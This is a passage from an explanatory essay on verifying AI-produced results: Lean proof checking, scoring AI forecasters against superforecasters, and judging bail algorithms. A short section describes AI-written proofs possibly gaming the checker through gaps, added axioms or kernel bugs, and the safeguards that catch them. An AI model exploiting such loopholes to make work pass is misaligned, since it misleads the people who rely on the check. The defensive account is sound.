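  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line names the theorem `and_swap` and lets p and q stand for any two propositions. The claim is between the second colon and the `:=`. There, ∧ means "and", and → means "if the left side holds, so does the right".

The proof follows the word `by`. The instruction `intro h` assumes p ∧ q and names this assumption h, which leaves q ∧ p to prove. `apply And.intro` splits this into two goals, q and then p, because proving an "and" means proving both halves. The right half of h proves q, and the left half proves p. If someone swapped the last two lines, Lean would report an error, because `h.left` proves p where a proof of q is required.

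Lean uses these instructions to build a complete proof, which a person could also write directly as `fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩`. This function takes a proof of p and a proof of q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean treats a proposition as a type of object and its proofs as the objects of that type, so checking a proof means checking that every function in it receives and returns objects of the right type. A small core program, the kernel, does this for both this short proof and the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof.

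The kernel checks every proof the same way, wherever it came from. A person can write `and_swap` by hand, or type `grind`, an instruction that makes Lean search for a proof automatically. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), the lecture notes from an MIT course, treats both such instructions and the output of AI systems as untrusted search. An AI that writes 999 nonsensical proofs and one correct one establishes the theorem as well as a careful mathematician would, though the failed attempts add to computing costs.

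A proof checker lets people rely on an answer without having an opinion about the system that produced it. This is unusual even in mathematics. No researcher can personally check every result they use, a problem that *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", so mathematicians have long relied on referees and on authors' reputations.

### What people still have to trust

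The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may exploit any loophole, and describes increasingly strict checks for them.

The simplest loophole is to leave a gap in the proof using Lean's keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing piece so that people can work on the rest. A proof can also rest on extra axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, so someone who may add axioms can add the theorem itself as one. The command `#print axioms` reveals both loopholes by listing everything a theorem assumes, which should include no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. In the strictest check, the user writes the theorem in a separate file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted code in a sandbox, where it can't tamper with anything, and tests whether the code proves exactly that theorem.

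The kernel can also contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated copy of nanoda, an independently written checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the proof exploited one programming mistake in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda. The Lean team had a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the problem.

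In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that the original kernel missed, and compared them to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only to find it won't start. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI cybersecurity system had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda had caught all of them, which is close to a counterexample.

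A second checker helps mainly against accidental errors. If two programs each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one bad proof in a million. That calculation fails if somebody is deliberately searching for a bad proof that both will accept.

Lean now ships with a checker called con-leche that addresses this more directly. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes how Claude, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote the checker and a proof that what it accepts can never lead to a contradiction. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the software that translates and runs con-leche could still have bugs. The approach is also somewhat circular because Lean's official kernel checked the proof, but a bug in that kernel would matter only if it affected this particular proof. *Riemann con leche*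 (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people used con-leche to check the Riemann proof when it appeared. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

For very long proofs, most people also have to trust whoever ran the checker. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that its author, a mathematician, tried to compile the proof at Anthropic's request and ran out of memory. He refused to say anything about it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled.

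### Does the formal statement mean what people think?

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The Xena Project gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles the statement without an error.

This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, so trying to prove it would expose the problem. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. Someone could therefore prove in Lean that subtracting one natural number from another never gives a negative result, and a reader who took the minus sign in its usual sense would believe something false.

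A Lean expert can usually spot such problems in a short statement, but some statements are enormous. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena post's author has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would indeed be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition loose enough to let in groups that don't belong, since that would make the theorem easier to prove.

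Artificial Wasteland's audit of its own web pages, *The Footprint Moved*, suggests how common mismatches are. It covers 26 Lean files behind pages that describe their results as machine-checked. Six different kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements in the pages' English text, which the kernels do not check, claimed more than the files proved.

The formal proof can also differ from the argument in the paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. They report that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still holds if the formal statement is right, but the Lean check doesn't guarantee the argument in the paper. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder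 than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts and doesn't prevent a competent person from reading one ten-line statement.

Mathematicians who want to build on a result need its definitions to be right as well as its proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are broadly optimistic about AI but worry about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think doing this poorly would probably cause lasting damage. A bad definition in a shared library would affect every later theorem that uses it.

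### The results of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company presented 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak statistical evidence that Lean would have helped, because there was only one mistake and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. A better reason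 to think Lean would have prevented the error is that the step after a wrong sign no longer follows, and a proof checker detects steps that don't follow.

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. The Xena Project counts 290 theorems in the release with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

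Missing Lean code isn't necessarily a bad sign either. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a well-known proof that relies on a computer being able to combine some strings of bits quickly. He left this step out when he wrote up the proof for his blog because it is so obvious, but it is very complicated to prove in Lean. He suggests that one of OpenAI's major results in his field came without Lean code for this sort of reason. The company supplied the code before he published the post.

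Other results in the release did come with formal proofs. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists the unique games conjecture (a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions) and a faster way to multiply matrices. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps, while OpenAI's takes about n^2.25. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* reports that in November the company also proved that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4, though many researchers had expected it to be 2.

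On 26 October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 on which hundreds of other results depended. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c above zero, every method for solving 3-SAT with n switches needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)). The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c above zero, the exponent falls below cn once n is large enough. Anthropic published its own refutation the same day, and by 28 October the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. The simpler proofs give people a second reason to believe the result and a much better chance of understanding it.

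OpenAI's Lean file proves a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but one that is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. The title of Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) overstates a different issue with Anthropic's file. Lean's kernel checked the steps of the formal proof. The copies of the AI reviewed the work and compared the Lean file with the printed paper, a comparison no kernel can make. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has since read both companies' formal statements, but without comparing them with the papers. For someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is false, reading the formal statements is more useful than comparing them with the papers.

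### What follows from a proved theorem

None of this helps much with solving 3-SAT in practice. The "O" in the running time hides a constant factor. Even if that constant were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the formula would give about 2^1,051 steps for a thousand switches, which is more than the 2^1,000 needed to try every setting. For a million switches, it would reduce the exponent by only about 3%. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity that no version of the algorithm will beat the methods that working programs already use. He also points out that the results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true.

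In cryptography, a theorem's practical consequences can matter more than the theorem itself. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record's December report, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes the proofs as machine-checked in Lean. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential.

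Banks and governments mostly wanted to know whether their encryption was still safe. The theorem doesn't settle that, because the answer depends on whether the standards in use rely on lattices of the affected kind, how large those lattices are, and what future quantum computers will be able to do. The *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break the two main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. Lean can confirm that the algorithm works as described, but not the panel's forecast that it will improve.

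### Software, diagnoses and policies

The same method works for programs, because a program is already written in a formal language. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct. The theorem, printed in slides from Lean (2026), guarantees that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data fits within the size limit the user sets.

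That is much stronger than testing, which covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. But the theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller or the program to be fast, so a "compressor" that left every file unchanged could satisfy it, with a matching decompressor. The translated library also passed zlib's ordinary tests, which people still need for anything the theorem leaves out.

Stating what a program should do gets harder as the goal gets vaguer. In a later talk, *Lean: Extensible, Scalable, Trusted*, de Moura (2026) presents a project to verify Signal, a messaging service that more than 100 million people use. To prove that messages are secure, someone first has to define what an attacker can see and do. Any such definition would probably exclude an attacker who reads the screen over the user's shoulder, so the proof would not cover that attack.

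In medical diagnosis, the difficulty is getting the facts into the formal statement. Given a definition of appendicitis and a description of a patient, a checker could confirm that the description meets the definition. It couldn't confirm that the pain started where the patient said, or that the laboratory hadn't mixed up two samples. Checkers can still help with parts of the problem, such as confirming that a prescription contains no pair of drugs from a list of dangerous combinations.

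Proofs about policy also depend on assumptions that may not hold in the real world. An AI could prove that, in a particular economic model, raising the pension age by a year cuts spending by 2%. If people close to retirement don't behave as the model assumes, the savings won't appear, even though the theorem is true. To state formally that one pension reform is better than another, someone would also have to decide how much a loss to pensioners counts against a gain to taxpayers.

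## Scoring forecasts once the outcome is known

Nobody can prove in advance what a country will spend on pensions in 2030, but the accounts for that year will show whose forecast was closest. One close forecast may be luck, so judging a forecaster's skill requires scoring many forecasts.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring human experts' forecasts in the 1980s. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how Tetlock collected checkable political and economic predictions, waited for the outcomes, and concluded in 2005 that the specialists had barely outperformed random guessing. Tetlock later found a small group of people who did much better, called "superforecasters", who now serve as a human baseline for AI systems.

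### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The formula only works with numerical probabilities, so it can't be used to score an answer like "quite likely".

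Suppose two forecasters answer the same four questions.

| Outcome | Careful forecaster | Squared gap | Bold forecaster | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Didn't happen | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Happened | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Didn't happen | 10% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.81 |
| **Average** | | **0.075** | | **0.204** |

The bold forecaster was closer on three questions out of four, but one confident mistake cost more than all the careful forecaster's hedging.

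Squaring the gap also makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster says, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 if they say 70%, 0.25 if they say 90%, and 0.30 if they say 100%. Without the squaring, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so exaggerating would lower it. Exaggerating can still help in a contest with one big prize, because bold forecasters tend to finish near the top or near the bottom.

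### How many questions it takes

Luck has a large effect on these scores. Suppose one forecaster's true Brier score is 0.02 better than another's, and the difference between their scores on each question has a standard deviation of 0.15. Over n questions, the 95% margin of error on the average difference is 1.96 × 0.15/√n. That margin shrinks to 0.02 when n is (1.96 × 0.15/0.02)², or about 216.

Even with 216 questions, the better forecaster would have a statistically significant lead only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below 0.02 as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 440 questions. With 50 questions, the worse forecaster would finish ahead about one time in six. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, which wouldn't be true of ten questions about the same election.

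### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, runs a benchmark called ForecastBench. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus and more often concern one-off events. Nobody knows the outcomes when the systems answer, which rules out a recurring worry in the medical studies, that the answers might have been in the training data.

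In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model combine them. Its difference from superforecasters had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, so a gap at least that large would be common if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

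ForecastBench publishes an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. General-purpose models with no special tuning score just over 61. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all happened would score 68.9, so superforecasters are far from perfect.

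The comparison has one serious weakness, which is that thirty-nine superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. ForecastBench therefore has to adjust for question difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. Using the benchmark's public data, Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 resolved market questions from 2024. The market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters were better by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its later questions.

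Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is therefore 0.0047. The intervals Dominus reports imply a margin of error of about 0.024, five times the lead itself. The adjustment also assumes that beating the market by a given amount was equally hard in both periods. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, the comparison understates what the AI systems can do. The published index can also be misleading, because it changes when the pool of questions changes. On market questions, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because newer and harder questions had been added, even though their forecasts were the same.

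Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, has raised further objections. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. Taking the median of 39 people's forecasts recovers some of the benefit of teamwork, but not what they would have learned from discussion. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, also from Good Judgment, quotes a survey respondent who worried that if enough AI systems were tested, one would eventually beat the human mark by chance. This is a fair objection to any claim based on the top entry of a long leaderboard.

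A new round would resolve most of this, because people and AI systems could answer the same questions at the same time. The institute scheduled one for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in October that it was gathering more human forecasts.

### Contests with professional forecasters

The forecasting site Metaculus already runs contests of this kind. It gives a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") some of the same questions as the AI bots in its tournaments. In spring 2026 they shared 99 questions, on topics such as Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus also formed a team of ten bots, chosen by their results on other questions so that luck on the shared questions could not earn a bot a place.

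For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the outcome that occurred. A score of zero means they did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
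| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

If the Pros gave 60% to something that happened, a score of −20.03 means the bots gave it 49%. A score of −1.25 means they gave it 59.3%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%.

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table is calculated from that p-value and is wider than the spring interval, so the summer score is weaker evidence that the two teams are equal, even though it is closer to zero. The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be luck, but the change between spring and summer could easily be luck. If the bots really were 1.25 points worse, confirming that would take more than eight seasons like the spring one.

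The best individual forecasters are still human. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, compared with nine in spring. A bot team's score also depends on which bots are chosen. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten bots.

In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with about fifty questions a season, bots and people compete as individuals. According to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), people took the first two places in spring and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. That seems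 right, because fifty questions are too few for small differences in skill to reliably determine who wins.

Results take a long time to arrive, even for short-range questions. Metaculus released its spring analysis, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), in September, about five months after the last questions closed.

### Are the systems copying the market?

For each market question, ForecastBench gives participants the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. A system could do quite well by repeating that price. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger named GPT-4.5 the best model at the time, with a Brier score of 0.101. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and complains that nobody has checked whether the newer leading models also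 follow the prices this closely.

Dominus did so a month later, with 423,396 forecasts. Someone who submitted the market price they were shown would score about 70.9 on the market index. ForecastBench's own baseline models score 68.1 when they see the price, which is less than they would score by copying it. Without the price they score 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries score no higher than someone who copied the price would.

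Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price participants were shown. This overstates the result, because the calculation uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the one participants saw. Most entries still did worse than that earlier price.

The best forecasters score well above the copier, with 76.6 for Cassi's system and 75.6 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". Tested individually, Cassi and the superforecasters also beat the fresher price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Neither result remains significant after correcting for the 527 tests run. Dominus argues that no correction is needed for these two, because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is stronger for the superforecasters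 than for Cassi, because the institute had singled out Cassi for topping the same leaderboard.

Other evidence also suggests that AI forecasters do more than copy market prices. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that does worse than busy prediction markets on its own, but improves on the market's forecast when the two are combined. A system that only copied the price could not do this. It also could not make money, since profit requires disagreeing with the price and being right. One founder told Alexander that his bot had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. At fair odds, no betting strategy has more than about a 1-in-57,000 chance of doing that, so luck is a poor explanation unless tens of thousands of people tried. However, the founder reported this result himself,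 and the bot's speed may have mattered as much as its accuracy.

The Financial Times found less independence when it tested an AI system on US interest rate decisions. The system only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when its superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at times below 90%. The cut happened, but the squared error was 0 for the superforecasters and less than 0.01 for the market. That difference is trivial, and there are only eight scheduled meetings a year on which to compare them.

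When a system can see and copy the market price, a high score is weak evidence of how well it will forecast without one. This matters to users because most people's questions are not on Polymarket, and anyone whose question is there can look up the price for free.

### Is there a ceiling just above the human level?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple software. They think people already forecast these events nearly as accurately as possible, because most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the events themselves.

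If an event has a 70% chance, given everything anyone could know, even an ideal forecaster should expect a Brier score of 0.21 on it. Better forecasting can reduce only the other term in the formula for the expected score, (p − q)². Narayanan and Kapoor claim that this term is already small for the best human forecasters.

A 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues supports them. It found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football games and 6% on films' box office takings. Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games close to coin flips, which leaves little room for skill to improve forecasts. Reeves's team had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, where the markets still had only a small advantage. Alexander's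 better argument is that on Metaculus, the Pros' Brier score is 0.13 lower than that of someone who always answers 50%, while the same gap in the football data was about 0.04. Geopolitics is evidently more predictable than football, so a limit found in football doesn't apply to it.

Alexander puts the odds at 70–30 that AI systems will go far beyond the best humans, and offers three rough estimates of how far. By these estimates, if a market puts an event at 50% and the event is going to happen, the best possible AI would on average give it a probability of 54%, 56% or 62%. The highest figure is based on chess, where programs can now give the best humans a handicap of more than two pawns. But chess involves no chance, so it can't be used to estimate how much of politics is random.

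The current results fit both views, since both allow AI to reach the human level. To refute Narayanan and Kapoor, AI systems would have to beat teams of trained people clearly and repeatedly on geopolitical questions that both groups answered at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor put no number on "meaningfully", but Metaculus's contests could detect quite a small lead. In a season as precise as spring 2026, a bot score of about +4 would be statistically significant, which corresponds to bots giving 62.4% where the Pros give 60%. If the score stays near zero for several years while the same models keep improving at other things, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right. Alexander expects to have a good idea within a year and a decisive answer within two.

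### Where outcomes are plentiful

Hurricane forecasts can be scored within days. The US National Hurricane Center normally issues a new forecast for each storm every six hours, with positions up to five days ahead, and satellites soon show where the storm went. For a ten-day storm, that makes about forty forecasts. Each can be scored by its error in miles, which is more informative than a yes or no.

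As a result, people could quickly establish that AI had improved on earlier methods. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that up to 6 September the model had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts that season, by as much as 30% at five days. Forecasts of the same storm tend to be wrong in similar ways, so forty of them provide much less evidence than forty independent tests, but forecasters can test the model on new storms every year. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, there must also be a limit to how accurate hurricane forecasts can get, though earlier models were evidently some way below it.

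Company earnings are another good source of outcomes, because thousands of firms report every quarter. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that a system from the startup Samaya beat analysts' estimates in 40 of 50 cases. Chance would produce a result that good about once in 85,000 attempts, but it may be the wrong baseline because companies usually report higher earnings than analysts predict. A program that raised every estimate slightly might also win often.

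### Questions unlike the ones in the tests

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, takes it as settled that AI systems match or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. He asks how quickly that success declines as the questions become less ordinary. Governments and businesses mostly need answers to these less ordinary questions.

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. The answer can be scored only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, getting the 216 scored questions in the earlier example would take about 1,080 conditional ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to think the systems have improved but are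 still worse than top superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not help with a decision. Voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, in which case a Democratic win would predict a weak economy without causing it. The institute is studying the difference between predicting and causing an outcome in the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

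Long-range questions can be scored eventually, but too late to help. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Their answers were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. The 7% answer took five minutes and cost $8. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake, perhaps because they relied on the same sources. A contradiction between a system's own forecasts would at least show immediately that something was wrong.

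Forecasts can also be good overall but poor on important subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

AI progress seems to be one of the difficult subjects. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that year. A single miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

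He also asked the two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One said 1% and the other 2.2%. For someone deciding whether to fund a campaign for the treaty, the second answer makes success more than twice as likely. Yet if 2.2% were correct, it would take about 2,300 independent questions of the same kind to show by Brier score that it was the better forecast. Alexander, whose movement is campaigning for the treaty, accepted neither number. He thought the question was too different from those the systems had proved themselves on, and noted that AI experts had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters in the past. Both are reasonable grounds for doubt, but he admits that he rejected the systems' advice the first time it seriously challenged his views.

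## Judging decisions when the other choice is never observed

Decisions are harder to score than forecasts, because the choice determines which outcome people see. A forecast about a given year can be scored once the year is over, but if a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court if released.

### A hundred defendants

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 60 and jails the other 40 until their trials. Twelve of those released fail, meaning they miss a court date or commit another crime. An algorithm would also have released 60 people, made up of 45 whom the judge released and 15 whom the judge jailed. It would have jailed the other 15 people the judge released.

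Court records show outcomes for the 15 people whom only the judge would release. Suppose 6 of them failed. The algorithm would have avoided those 6 failures, but not the 6 among the 45 people both would release. The records don't show how many failures there would have been among the 15 people whom only the algorithm would release, so its total could be anywhere from 6 to 21, compared with the judge's 12.

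Released defendants who look similar on paper may be a poor guide to how the 15 jailed defendants would have behaved, because the judge may have jailed those 15 for reasons that never reached the records, such as a threat shouted at a witness. If 20% of the similar defendants failed and the 15 failed at the same rate, about 3 of the 15 would fail, bringing the algorithm's total to 9 failures, a quarter fewer than the judge's. If 60% of the 15 would have failed, the total would be 15, a quarter more than the judge's. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions selected which cases have a known outcome.

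Bail is one of the easier examples. A person in jail can't skip court, so only release has an uncertain result. In medicine, both options usually have uncertain results. A patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it, and one who dies without the drug might have died even with it.

### Using the lenient judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made the best-known attempt to work around the missing outcomes. They trained an algorithm on New York City court records to predict which defendants would fail if released, mainly by not returning to court. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. A lenient judge's records therefore contain outcomes for the kind of people a strict judge would have jailed.

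Suppose a second, more lenient judge gets a similar group of 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 20 fail. The algorithm picks the 20 it rates riskiest among those 80. If 11 of those 20 failed, jailing all 20 would leave 60 people released, of whom 9 failed. The first judge also released 60 people, and 12 failed. This comparison uses only observed outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 80 people. With only 100 defendants per judge, a difference of three could easily be luck, so the method needs far more cases.

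The comparison also leaves part of the problem unsolved. It shows only that the algorithm is better at choosing whom to jail next, because the lenient judge had already jailed 20 people before the algorithm started. Kleinberg and colleagues had to make assumptions about people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, and they ran their simulations under several different assumptions.

The algorithm could reduce crime by up to an estimated 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. For the judge with 100 defendants, that would mean about 9 failures instead of 12, or about 23 people in jail instead of 40.

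*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes where the judges seemed to go wrong. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not only among the riskiest. Judges also paid too much attention to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and jail low-risk people accused of something serious.

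A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges themselves did. Such a model learns what judges usually do with a given type of case and leaves out whatever made them decide differently on a particular day. If those departures had mostly reflected useful information, the model should have done worse than the judges.

### Aims the algorithm wasn't scored on

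Judges may care about things that the score doesn't measure. Suppose a father has a 40% chance of missing court, but a judge releases him because he would lose his job if he were jailed. An algorithm that tracks only missed court dates would rate his release as a bad risk, though the judge may have predicted the risk accurately and decided it was worth taking. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem.

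Kleinberg and colleagues had several replies. They chose bail partly because the law gives judges a narrow task there. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges in this sample could consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, whereas a judge passing sentence also considers punishment and deterrence. The simulated gains held for every category of crime, including violent crime, and could be achieved while reducing racial disparities. They also remained when the researchers adjusted for the possibility that judges cared about defendants' jobs or marriages. These are good replies for the aims the researchers checked, but judges could have had others.

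Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data while assuming much less about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide where those mistakes occur would improve results. Letting it make every decision could improve or worsen them, depending on how bad one considers jailing people compared with releasing some who then commit misconduct. The case for using an algorithm to correct particular errors is therefore considerably stronger than the case for using one to replace the judge.

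### Risk scores in real courts

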